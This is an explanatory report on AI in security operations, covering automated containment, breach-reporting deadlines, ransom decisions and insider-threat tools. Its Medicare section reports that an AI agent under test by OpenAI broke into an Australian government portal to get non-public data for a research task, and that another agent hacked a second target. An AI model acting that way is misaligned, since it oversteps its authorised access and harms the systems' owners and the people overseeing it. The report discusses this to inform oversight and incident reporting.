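Operational technology (OT) means the computers that control physical equipment, such as valves, conveyor belts and power stations. Containment is harder in OT because disconnecting a computer doesn't necessarily make the equipment safe. A conveyor belt can usually stop safely, but a chemical reaction may need continued cooling, and operators who lose their screens can't see whether the cooling is still running.

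The main official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Australian Cyber Security Centre issued with other agencies in December 2025. It recommends that people oversee AI in operational technology and remain responsible for safety, and it advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. It also advises operators to plan for AI failure, so that staff can bypass the AI or return to manual control. Where AI needs data from the plant, the guidance recommends sending that data out rather than giving an outside system permanent access.

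The guidance covers AI in OT generally and doesn't list which containment actions software may take, but its principles rule out letting an AI agent in the SOC stop a production line on its own judgement. They don't rule out letting software cut only the plant's link to the office network. Engineers have to test this beforehand, because a plant that gets its orders or safety data through that link may not run without it.

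In a hospital, an analyst can safely isolate a receptionist's computer, but another machine that looks like an ordinary Windows device on the network may be showing a patient's heart rate to a nurse. Before turning on automatic isolation, the hospital has to record which machines are connected to patients. Clinicians should decide whether to isolate those machines, because they know if a ward can do without one for an hour.

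### Approving actions in advance

In the factory example, managers and engineers agreed in March on the conditions under which software could disconnect the control server at 3am in October. Security products already support simple versions of this pre-authorisation. With Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)*, for example, administrators choose in advance whether isolating a device needs approval and how long it lasts.

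The freight company might agree on these permissions after its breach:

- Software may end sessions, isolate office laptops and disable ordinary accounts when it has strong evidence from more than one source.
- It may isolate at most 20 laptops in an hour. After that the incident lead must approve any more, and can raise the limit with one call.
- Software may disable any administrator account except two emergency accounts.
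- If large amounts of data start leaving the customer server for an unfamiliar address, software may block the transfer, and the night analyst may take the server offline without ringing anyone.
- Only the operations director, or a named deputy, may shut down the booking service or disconnect a depot.

The third permission would have been reckless on the night of the breach, because disabling the administrator account would have stopped the lorries' route planning. The company first has to move the route-planning jobs to their own account, which might take an administrator an afternoon. After that, disabling the administrator account by mistake would do much less harm, and nobody would need to spend an hour discussing whether to do it. Much of the value of pre-authorisation comes from this kind of preparation, because managers asked to approve an action in advance have to find out what it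 would break.

Before switching on a permission, the company should run it in audit mode and count how often the software would have been wrong. If the software makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. After 300 simulated isolations of laptops without a mistake, for example, the error rate is probably below 1%. A company with thousands of alerts a day can collect 300 trials fairly soon, though repeated alerts about the same laptop don't count as independent.

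The company will never collect 300 trials for shutting down a depot. Its managers can rehearse that decision, write down when they would make it, and check that they can reconnect the depot afterwards. They can't measure how often software would get it right, so they should keep that decision themselves unless waiting would clearly be worse. Each permission also needs a named owner who can judge how much harm a mistake would do. The security chief can own the permission for the laptops. Ownership of the permission for the customer server has to include the operations director, who should sign it on an ordinary working day and review it whenever the server is given a new use.

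## Legal reporting: what people must decide and by when

Isolating the clerk's laptop affected only the freight company's own staff. Once the intruder had copied 40,000 customer records, the company also had to work out whom the law required it to tell, and how soon. Legal deadlines are hours or days long, so people usually have time to think. But some deadlines start before the lawyers have heard of the incident, and meeting them requires judgements that people can't make from logs alone, such as whether the stolen records could be used to hurt anyone.

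### The main reporting duties

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data, and the UK kept much the same breach rules after it left. Under Article 33, an organisation that controls personal data must report a breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A late report must explain the delay. Under Article 34, the organisation must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high, though usually not if strong encryption makes the data unreadable. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental loss as well as unauthorised access, so ransomware that locks up customer records without copying them still counts.

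Two other EU laws cover service disruption as well as data breaches. NIS2, a 2022 directive, applies to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital services. Each member state writes it into national law, so details differ. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms.

Item 1.05 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K requires listed American companies to disclose serious cyber incidents to investors. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* lists this among the duties that will continue alongside a broader law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). CIRCIA will require organisations in critical sectors to report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), but this duty has not begun.

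| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who gets the report | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 33 | Becoming aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Data protection authority | Is a risk to people unlikely? |
| GDPR Article 34 | A breach that is likely to cause high risk | Without undue delay | The people affected | Is the risk to them high? |
| NIS2 Article 23 | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | National cyber response team or regulator | Is serious disruption or harm possible? |
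| DORA Article 19 | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and normally no more than 24 after becoming aware | Financial regulator | Did it affect critical services, and how badly? |
| SEC Item 1.05 | Deciding that an incident is material | Four business days | Investors, through a public filing | Would a reasonable investor think it important? |
| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | Reasonably believing that a substantial incident has occurred | 72 hours | CISA | Is it substantial? |

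One incident can trigger several of these deadlines. A European bank whose customer database has been copied may have to send its financial regulator a first report within hours, notify its data protection authority within three days, and write to its customers. DORA also requires an intermediate report 72 hours after the first one and a final report about a month later.

### Changes that have not taken effect

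Organisations in the EU still have 72 hours to report a personal data breach, because a proposal to change the rules has not become law. Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* explains that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the deadline to 96 hours and to require a report only when a high risk is likely. The EU's governments backed both changes as a negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin only when its members have agreed their own position, The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

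The higher threshold would change more than the extra day would. A company could decide by itself that the theft of 40,000 addresses poses some risk but not a high one, and the regulator might never learn of the breach. The higher threshold would spare regulators many trivial reports, but it would also remove an outside check on companies, which have an interest in rating the risk as low.

CISA sent its final CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, after missing a September target. The rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and its final terms and start date were unknown. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that it will take effect in early 2027. CISA estimates that about 316,000 organisations could be covered.

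*The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (Shelby, 2026) explains that Britain's bill would require reports at 24 and 72 hours and extend the rules to data centres and managed service providers. A firm like the one that watches the freight company's alerts at night could then have its own reporting duties. The bill was not yet law on 24 November 2026, when MPs voted by 260 to 98 to reject one of the House of Lords' amendments, according to *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Ayes and Noes, 2026). That vote sent the matter back to the Lords.

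Mandatory reporting under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began in September 2026 (Stephenson Harwood, *Data And Cyber Update*, 2026). Companies that make software and connected devices must now report flaws that attackers are exploiting. The duty falls on manufacturers, so it doesn't affect a freight company that only uses those products.

### When an organisation becomes "aware"

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its Guidelines 9/2022 that an organisation is aware of a breach once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. The reporting deadline doesn't run during a short initial investigation, but the organisation must start that investigation promptly. The guidelines are not law and a court could disagree with them, but the authorities that wrote them also impose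 the fines.

Suppose the freight company's SIEM flagged the odd login at 9pm on Thursday. The alert alone didn't give the company reasonable certainty of a breach. At 9.45pm the night analyst accepted the AI agent's finding that an intruder probably controlled the clerk's account, and declared an incident. If the clerk's laptop held customers' details, a cautious lawyer would start the reporting clock at 9.45pm. By 10.15pm staff knew that the intruder had reached the server with the customer files, and the company could hardly claim that the clock hadn't started.

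The safe deadline is therefore 9.45pm on Sunday. A general EU regulation on time limits requires any period of two days or more to include two working days, which might give the company longer, but relying on that would be unwise. The intruder's demand for money came on Monday, so if the company had waited for it as proof of theft, it would already have been late.

In the United States, the 72-hour reporting period under CIRCIA will start when an organisation has a "reasonable belief" that a reportable incident has occurred. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* describes this as a lower bar than confirmation, though the belief needs some factual basis. It also warns that organisations lose hours during real incidents because nobody has settled who has the authority to decide that the bar has been met.

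The SEC's reporting deadline runs from when the company decides that the incident is material, which gives companies a reason to put off deciding. The rule therefore requires them to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2023, it gave examples of unreasonable delay, such as a board committee deferring its meeting for longer than it normally takes to convene.

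### The Twitter decision

Twitter missed the GDPR deadline because the news of a breach took too long to reach the right person. A fault in its Android app had made some users' private tweets public when they changed their email address, affecting at least 88,726 people in Europe. An outside researcher reported the fault on 26 December 2018 through a scheme that pays people for finding faults. One contractor passed the report to a second, which assessed it and told Twitter's American company on 29 December.

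The security team there looked at the report on 2 January. They decided it wasn't a security issue but might be a data protection one, and told the lawyers, who decided the next day to treat it as an incident. On 4 January staff opened the formal response but forgot to add the data protection officer to the ticket. The officer found out in a meeting on 7 January. Twitter's Irish company, which was legally responsible for European users' data, notified the Irish regulator on 8 January.

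Twitter's report was well within the 72-hour limit if counted from 7 January, but the Irish Data Protection Commission refused to count from then. It held in its December 2020 decision that Twitter's Irish company should have been aware of the breach by 3 January at the latest, because it was responsible for having an effective way to hear about breaches from the American company that handled data for it. Otherwise, an organisation could postpone its deadline by having poor internal communications. The Commission fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting late and failing to document the breach properly.

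People handled every step in that chain, and no one took very long. Twitter blamed the delay on staffing over Christmas. An AI triage tool could have shortened several of the steps, but one that sorted reports into "security" and "not security" might have misrouted this report too, since routing it correctly depended on recognizing that a software fault had legal consequences.

### Whether an unread AI verdict starts the clock

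Neither the Board's guidelines nor the Twitter decision deals with a verdict that software has produced and nobody has read, so how the rules apply to one has to be inferred. Regulators have settled that an organisation needs a reasonable degree of certainty about a breach, can take a short time to investigate, and must have a working way to escalate it internally. They have also settled that the clock can start before the data protection officer knows.

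An ordinary unread alert almost certainly doesn't make an organisation aware of a breach. In the invented SOC, fewer than 5% of even the escalated alerts are real, which is far below reasonable certainty.

The case is harder when the AI's verdict is well supported. Suppose an AI agent reports at 10.15pm on Thursday that an intruder has copied the customer database, and attaches the logs that prove it. The agent has been right in 98 of its last 100 such reports, but nobody opens this one until Monday. The company could argue that awareness means a person knowing something, and that a report nobody has read is like a smoke alarm ringing in an empty building. A regulator could reply that the company chose the agent to investigate on its behalf, held all the evidence on Thursday night, and failed to read it because its own arrangements were poor, much as Twitter's had been.

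The regulator's argument seems stronger, at least where the tool has a good record and the company relies on it for other decisions. The law isn't settled, but a likely compromise would start the clock when a competent analyst could reasonably have read and checked the report, perhaps an hour or two after it arrived.

Automatic containment is weak evidence that a company was aware of a breach. Under the cost rule, software should isolate a laptop even when the chance of a real intrusion is only 2%, so isolation doesn't show reasonable certainty. But if the company labels such events "confirmed breach" in its records, a regulator may take the label literally. The company should instead record the probability and the reason for the action.

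A company that leaves a correct AI verdict unread for three days will have trouble under some other provision, even if it wins the argument that it was not yet "aware" of the breach. Article 32 of the GDPR requires appropriate security, and under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, authorities can punish poor security and late notification as two infringements. Britain's regulator fined Capita for weak security, including a slow response to an alert. The SEC penalised the printing company R.R. Donnelley in 2024 partly because its procedures didn't get information about alerts to the people who decide on disclosure.

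### Judging the risk to people

To decide whether to report, the freight company has to judge how likely the theft is to harm its customers and how bad the harm could be. The Board's guidelines list what to consider, including the kind and sensitivity of the data, how easily someone could identify the people in it, how many there are, and whether any are especially vulnerable.

Software can collect most of these facts faster than a lawyer. It can work out which files the intruder opened, count the customers in each country, list the fields in each record, check whether the data was encrypted, and draft the form. With 40,000 records on a server that several departments use, this might save one of the three days.

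The AI tool is much less able to assess what the facts mean for the people concerned. A stolen delivery address is a nuisance for most of the company's customers, but it could be extremely dangerous for a woman hiding from a violent former partner. Regular deliveries from a specialist pharmacy might reveal that someone has HIV, even though the database has no field called "health". A language model might well list both possibilities if prompted. But somebody still has to decide whether a grave danger to perhaps two or three unknown people makes the risk "high", because the law sets no numerical threshold.

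The Board's published examples help with ordinary cases. In one, ransomware encrypted the records of a few dozen employees and customers of an agricultural company. The logs showed that no data had left the network, and the company rebuilt most of the data from paper in five working days, which slightly delayed some orders. The Board considered that the company should tell the regulator but not the customers. Software could match a new incident to examples like this and suggest an answer. But the match depends heavily on the claim that no data left the network, and a search of the logs can come back empty because the relevant logs are missing. A person should check that claim before the company relies on it as a reason not to notify.

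### Judging what matters to investors

Materiality concerns shareholders rather than the people whose data is exposed, so an incident can be material without harming those people, or the reverse. A ransomware attack that stops a factory for a month may be very important to shareholders without exposing any personal data. The theft of thirty addresses from a women's refuge could endanger lives but not affect the share price of the company that stored them.

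Under American case law, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For events that may or may not happen, the Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that companies should weigh the probability of the event against its size. Suppose a listed freight company has revenue of $200 million, gets 30% of it from one retailer, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the retailer will leave because of the breach. The expected loss of yearly revenue is:

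0.10 × 0.30 × $200 million = $6 million

That is 3% of revenue, which software could quickly calculate from the company's accounts and someone's estimate of the 10%. If the company treated anything under 5% as immaterial, it would disclose nothing, yet many investors would want to know that it might lose almost a third of its sales. The SEC's staff warned in 1999 against judging accounting errors only by a percentage like this, and when the SEC adopted Item 1.05, it told companies to consider harm to reputation and customer relationships as well as financial harm.

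The 10% is a judgement, and the logs contain nothing about it. The sales director who talks to the retailer each week is probably best able to estimate it. The company's lawyers and finance chief also have to consider how the disclosure would compare with what the company has already told investors about its security. AI can assemble the costs and find comparable filings, but executives have to put their names to the answer and defend it if shareholders sue.

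DORA leaves less to this kind of judgement because it sets numerical thresholds. An incident that affects critical services is generally major if it meets at least two further criteria, for example more than 100,000 clients affected and costs above €100,000. It is also major if an intruder has gained malicious access that may lead to data loss. Software can apply these thresholds quite well once people at the bank have decided which services are critical, which they can do months in advance. The bank has only four hours after classification to send the first report, so it would be sensible to have software classify the incident and a person check the result.

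### What the law reserves to people

None of these laws contains a general duty to have a person approve what security software does. Usually no legal rule stops a SOC from letting software isolate laptops, or even send the first notice to a regulator. Two provisions that people often cite for such a duty are narrower than commonly thought.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws, usually with a right to ask for a person to intervene. Disabling the clerk's account overnight probably wouldn't have effects that serious, but dismissing her because software identified her as the culprit certainly would. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be a decision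 under Article 22 if a lender draws heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a human resources manager who approves whatever the AI concludes may not satisfy the law, though the case was about loans, not employees. Britain loosened its version of the rule in 2025.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems. They must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. That is closer to a human on the loop than a human in the loop, because nobody has to approve each action. (The exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match.)

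Most SOC tools probably fall outside Article 14. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, but its preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from that category. An AI tool that watches employees for signs of disloyalty may still be high-risk, because the Act's high-risk list includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. It is still unclear whether a particular insider-threat tool fits that description. The same software might be exempt when used to detect intruders but high-risk when the company uses it to assess staff.

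These duties do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. The amendments had only been provisionally agreed when De Smedt wrote in May, but the EU adopted them on 29 June, according to *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law, 2026).

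The law is stricter about who is responsible. Under NIS2, a company's management must approve and supervise its security measures, and national law must allow managers to be held liable. DORA makes the management of a financial firm ultimately responsible for its technology risk. Directors remain responsible even when they let software act on their behalf.

Letting software report every suspected breach would be impractical. If the invented SOC's 210 daily escalations all went straight to the regulator, the company would send more than 76,000 notices a year, nearly all of them false alarms. A person, or a much better tool, has to decide that an incident is real before the company reports it.

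### The Medicare case

At around 4am or 5am Australian time on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing hacked into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from one agency. It retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

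Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after searching through billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42am on 10 September. That was 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after the team had documented it.

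OpenAI sent the email to an address where the public can report security flaws, and the agency's staff found it during a daily check at 2.12pm the next day, almost 36 hours later. They began to confirm the flaw on the Monday. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after the email was sent.

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "our response here was not good enough". He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to speak to their technical counterparts.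 Twitter's security team had made a similar mistake when it classified a privacy failure by whether it was a security issue. In both cases, technically skilled people were slow to see that they needed to inform someone else.

A 72-hour reporting law might not have fixed this, because most breach laws put the duty on the organisation whose systems or data an intruder has reached, and here the intrusion came from OpenAI. There may also have been no personal data involved, so a law like the GDPR might not have required anyone to report it. Services Australia couldn't report a breach it didn't know about, and Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

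Australia is considering mandatory reporting of cyber incidents that involve AI, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A clause added to Britain's bill would let the government gather information about incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller, in *Cyber security*, objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had, and that reporting near misses would remain voluntary. He works in AI security and has an interest in stricter rules. But his first point has some support, because OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare break-in only after reviewing past runs, almost two months after it happened.

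### Early notice or accurate notice

OpenAI had some reason to want to get the facts right first, because an early notice may be wrong. It can also frighten customers who turn out to be unaffected, take responders away from containing the intruder, give lawyers statements to quote in court, and warn an intruder whom the company is secretly watching. If companies report every suspicion, regulators may stop reading the reports carefully, just as analysts do when they get too many alerts.

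Waiting for complete facts can take months. OpenAI's wider search for similar incidents covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. Meanwhile, the flaw in the Medicare portal stayed open to anyone else who found it. The government could have closed it in August with one sentence of information, even without knowing why the agent had broken in.

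Staged reports remove most of the conflict between reporting quickly and reporting accurately. The GDPR allows an organisation to supply information in phases, and the Board's guidelines say there is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach. NIS2's early warning has to state little more than whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. NIS2 also provides that reporting doesn't by itself increase liability. A company that files under Item 1.05 can say what it doesn't yet know and amend the filing later, and CIRCIA will require supplementary reports when substantial new information appears.

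However, a first report can contain too little information to help anyone. Criminals attacked Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments, in February 2024. Its first entry in the US health department's breach register did not appear until July and gave the number of people affected as 500, a placeholder that was no use to patients. The figure rose to 100 million in October and to about 190 million in January 2025.

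The right balance between speed and accuracy depends on who receives the notice. A regulator expects corrections, so the freight company loses little by writing on Saturday that an intruder may have copied up to 40,000 customer records and that it will know more in a week. If the number turns out to be 12,000, it sends an update. Customers are more likely to remember the first figure and may ignore the second letter. The company should write to them early if there is something they can do immediately, such as change a password, and otherwise wait a few days until it can tell them which of their details were copied. Its data protection officer and lawyer have time to decide this properly if somebody calls them on Thursday night.

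OpenAI changed its practice after the Medicare case. Kwon told the inquiry that the company now monitors training in real time, with an alarm if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. He said it also notifies the affected party even before it fully understands what happened. KBC reports that when an agent hacked another Australian target, OpenAI told the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

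Software could also help an organisation avoid missing a reporting deadline because nobody responded. Once a person has declared an incident, the software could start a timer and send a draft early warning to whoever has authority to submit it. If neither that person nor a deputy has answered after 20 hours, the software could submit the warning by default, marked as preliminary. Nothing in NIS2's text requires a person to submit it. A mistaken warning would require an apologetic follow-up, which is much less serious than having to explain to a regulator why nobody responded.

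## Ransom payments, suspected employees and other ethical decisions

The freight company could meet every reporting deadline and still treat people badly. By Monday it had to decide whether to pay the intruder a ransom, and someone in human resources had asked whether the accounts clerk had sold her password. People usually call decisions like these ethical because the harm falls on people who have no say, because values conflict, and because someone must answer for the result. It doesn't follow that a person must make every such decision.

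Software already harms people who have no say in its use, as when an email filter blocks a stranger's job application. Nobody wants a person to approve each block. It is enough that somebody considered those strangers when setting up the filter. Conflicts between values don't always need a fresh decision either. If the same conflict keeps returning in the same form, managers can settle it once and let software apply the answer. Software can't be held responsible, so a person has to answer for what it does. But an operations director who authorises software to act on the customer server can answer for its actions even if she was asleep when they happened.

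It is therefore often enough for people to be responsible for the policy rather than decide each case. But a person has to decide the individual case when a mistake would be grave and the facts could matter in ways that nobody listed beforehand, as with a ransom payment. A person also has to decide any case in which someone deserves a hearing, such as a suspected employee, because a policy is written before there is an accusation for the employee to answer.

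The security profession has two ethics statements that are useful for noticing whose interests a team has forgotten, but they are less help when principles conflict. The *Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012 for researchers who study computers and networks, has four principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing more good than harm), justice, and respect for law and public interest. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, has a code that lists twelve duties for responders, including confidentiality, respect for human rights, acting only within one's authority and reasoning from evidence. Beneficence might favour paying a ransom to reopen a hospital, even though the payment might harm the public interest by helping the gang attack another one.

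### What two companies got for their money

Extortionists sell a key that unlocks files, a promise not to publish stolen data, or both. A victim can test the key on a few files before paying but has no way to test the promise.

Change Healthcare, the American medical payments company, faced both threats in February 2024. Criminals using the name ALPHV logged in with stolen credentials on 12 February, copied data and, nine days later, locked the company's systems. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some rural doctors struggled to pay their staff. Andrew Witty, chief executive of the parent company UnitedHealth, told the US Senate that he made the decision to pay and that his overriding priority was to protect people's health information (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024). He confirmed a payment of $22 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One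 in Three Americans at Risk*. The California Attorney General (2024) dates the suspected payment to 1 March.

Paying the ransom did not secure the data. ALPHV worked with affiliates, who broke into companies for a share of the ransom. A second group, RansomHub, said that ALPHV had kept the affiliate's share, according to ITPro's *UnitedHealth Group admits to paying ransom after Change Healthcare cyber attack*. On 7 April RansomHub posted screenshots from what it claimed were four terabytes of the company's data and gave the company until 20 April to buy the data. RansomHub later took the listing down, and CyberScoop's *Stolen Change Healthcare data could contain information on ‘a substantial portion’* could not establish why. By then, according to the Senate HELP Committee's letter to UnitedHealth (2024), RansomHub had published several files of patients' personal information.

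Paying also didn't bring everything back quickly. The criminals had locked the backups too, and UnitedHealth rebuilt much of the system from scratch. A new version of the pharmacy network started on 7 March, six days after the payment, but engineers had been rebuilding since February, so the timing doesn't show that a decryption key helped. Infosecurity Magazine's *Conduent Agrees to Pay $80m to Settle Data Breach Class Action* (2026) reports more than 192 million victims. The ransom came to about 11 cents per victim, which would have been a low price if the criminals had kept their word.

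PowerSchool, which runs record-keeping software for schools, could get only a promise not to leak stolen data in return for a ransom, because its attacker had locked nothing and schools carried on as normal. The company learned of the theft on 28 December 2024, from a ransom demand for about $2.85 million in Bitcoin. The attacker threatened to leak data on more than 60 million students and 10 million teachers, including medical information, according to *Worcester College Student Sentenced to Four Years in Prison for Cyber Extortions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2025). PowerSchool paid within days. SC Media reports that it paid the full demand, though the company's letter about the payment gives no amount.

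One Wisconsin school district then told families that PowerSchool had "reasonable assurances" of deletion and that they needed to do nothing, WPR reported. In May 2025, school boards in Toronto and elsewhere received a new demand based on the same data. Cybersecurity Dive counted four districts in all. PowerSchool's chief executive, Gulati (2025), wrote to customers that there had always been a risk the criminals would keep the data. The criminals had shown PowerSchool a video of the deletion and later blamed the new demand on a member who had gone rogue, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Privacy Complaint Report* (2025). By November 2025, the Commissioner had seen no evidence that anyone had published or sold the data.

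Neither payment prevented a second demand, but two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and a company whose extortionist kept quiet has no reason to announce it. Any thief can copy a file before filming its deletion, and the rest of the gang may have copies too. The Commissioner advises organisations to assume that criminals may still use stolen data unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Organisations that follow this advice have to warn people and watch for fraud whether or not they pay.

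Refusing to pay can also hurt people badly. Lehigh Valley Health Network, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, refused to pay ALPHV in 2023. The criminals published patients' data, including nude photographs of people having cancer treatment. According to SC Media's *Lehigh Valley Health Network to settle breach class-action for $65M*, patients sued the group, accusing it of putting its own finances first while congratulating itself for standing up to hackers. The group hadn't asked the patients whether they wanted it to pay. In Finland in 2020, an extortionist who failed to get money from the psychotherapy company Vastaamo demanded it from about 30,000 of its patients instead.

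### Working through a ransom demand

Before deciding whether to pay a ransom, a company should find out whether it can recover without the attackers' decryption key. If it has clean backups, it doesn't need to buy the key. If it doesn't, it still has to estimate how much time the key would save. Ireland's health service needed months to recover even after the criminals gave it the key.

Danger to life is the strongest reason to pay. A 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, delayed a test result and contributed to a patient's death. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* treats such deaths as a risk of banning payments in the health sector. But the death supports paying only if the decryption key would have restored testing sooner than the engineers could without it. The person deciding whether to pay needs engineers to estimate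 how much time the key would save, if any, and clinicians to estimate how long patients can safely wait.

For stolen data, a rough calculation shows how much depends on the criminals' honesty. Suppose the freight company's intruder wants £400,000 and publication would do £3 million of harm to its customers. If payment cuts the chance of publication from 60% to 40%, it prevents:

(0.60 − 0.40) × £3 million = £600,000

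That is £200,000 more than the ransom, so paying does good overall only if the £400,000 helps the criminals do less than £200,000 of harm to later victims. If payment cuts the chance only to 50%, it prevents £300,000 of harm and isn't worth making, even ignoring later victims. Nobody knows these probabilities to within ten percentage points. An AI tool can check the backups, trace where earlier ransoms went and list the times a gang has broken its word. It has no data that would show how to weigh harm to a patient today against harm to an unknown victim next year.

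Paying also harms others because it shows other criminals that extortion works. In 2025 fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest share on record, and their payments totalled about $820 million. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) takes these figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. With so few victims paying, a company can't easily claim that everyone in its position pays.

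### What the law allows

In the United States, Britain and Australia, it is illegal to pay a person or group under sanctions without a government licence. The US Treasury can fine a company even if it didn't know who it was paying. Under its 2021 guidance on ransomware, the Treasury will normally refuse to license ransom payments, but will treat a prompt report to the police as a strong reason for leniency. A lawyer can check names and cryptocurrency addresses against sanctions lists, but gangs rename themselves and borrow each other's software. The Russian group Evil Corp began using other gangs' ransomware after the United States sanctioned it in 2019. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, so the risk of unknowingly paying someone under sanctions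 is growing.

| | Bans on payment, apart from sanctions | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal ban; some states, such as North Carolina and Florida, forbid public bodies to pay | CIRCIA will require a report within 24 hours of paying; not yet in force |
| United Kingdom | Planned for public bodies and critical infrastructure; not yet law | Planned for attacks on medium and large businesses; not yet law |
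| Australia | No general ban | Within 72 hours of paying, for most businesses with turnover above A$3 million and for certain critical infrastructure |

Australia's duty to report ransom payments began in May 2025 under its Cyber Security Act 2024. The American reporting duty is part of the pending CIRCIA rule, according to National Law Review.

On 3 December 2026, Britain announced plans to ban some ransomware payments, which it intends to include in a National Security Bill. Help Net Security, citing the BBC, reports that the ban will also cover extortion over stolen data alone, with fines for those who pay. Under the ban, a hospital in Lehigh Valley's position would not be allowed to pay. Businesses outside the ban could still pay. An earlier proposal would have made them notify the government first, but the announcement didn't mention it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans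 Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms*.

In the government's consultation, 72% of respondents supported the ban and 60% expected it to deter attacks on the organisations it covers, according to Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy*. Some of the 38 specialists at a 2025 workshop held by the think tank RUSI disagreed, arguing that most attackers are opportunists who don't target Britain in particular and that it probably has under a tenth of the world's victims. Critics also say that a ban punishes victims. Guy Segal of Sygnia, a firm that negotiates with extortionists, told TechRepublic that governments can refuse every ransom demand but businesses often can't.

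The hardest question about the ban is whether to exempt cases where lives are at risk. An exemption might save a patient, but it would also give criminals a reason to attack hospitals and to make the danger as great as possible. Without one, a hospital may one day have to leave its systems locked even though a working key is for sale. Because the choice affects so many people outside any one hospital, it seems better for Parliament to make it than for a chief executive facing a gang's deadline.

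### When software suspects an employee

Suppose the freight company also has an AI tool that looks for employees stealing data, and the tool reports that a named dispatcher has copied an unusual number of files. One of the company's 900 employees really is a thief. Over a year the tool flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest employees:

- thieves flagged: 1 × 0.90 = 0.9
- honest employees flagged: 899 × 0.01 = about 9

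The chance that the dispatcher is a thief is about 9%. If the 1% error rate applies to each week rather than the whole year, and the weeks are independent, the tool will flag about 366 honest employees at least once. A buyer should therefore ask what period a vendor's error rate covers.

More evidence can change the odds. Suppose the dispatcher sent the files to a personal storage account, and thieves do this ten times as often as honest employees whom the tool has flagged. The chance of theft then rises from 9% to about 50%. That justifies an investigation, but about half the employees flagged with this evidence are still innocent. For example, a manager may have asked for the files to be sent that way because the company's own system was down.

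The log also shows which account was used, but not who used it. The freight company's intruder used the accounts clerk's password, so the log listed every action under her name. The PowerSchool intruder used a subcontractor's account, and investigators never found out how the intruder got the password. A tool designed only to detect disloyal staff would have identified the wrong person in both cases.

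When the company disables the account, it can truthfully say that somebody may be misusing it, without accusing anyone. The security team should then save the logs before it speaks to the dispatcher, in case the dispatcher tries to tamper with them. It should also share the name only with the few people who need it, because colleagues who hear that someone is suspected of theft will remember it even if the investigation finds nothing.

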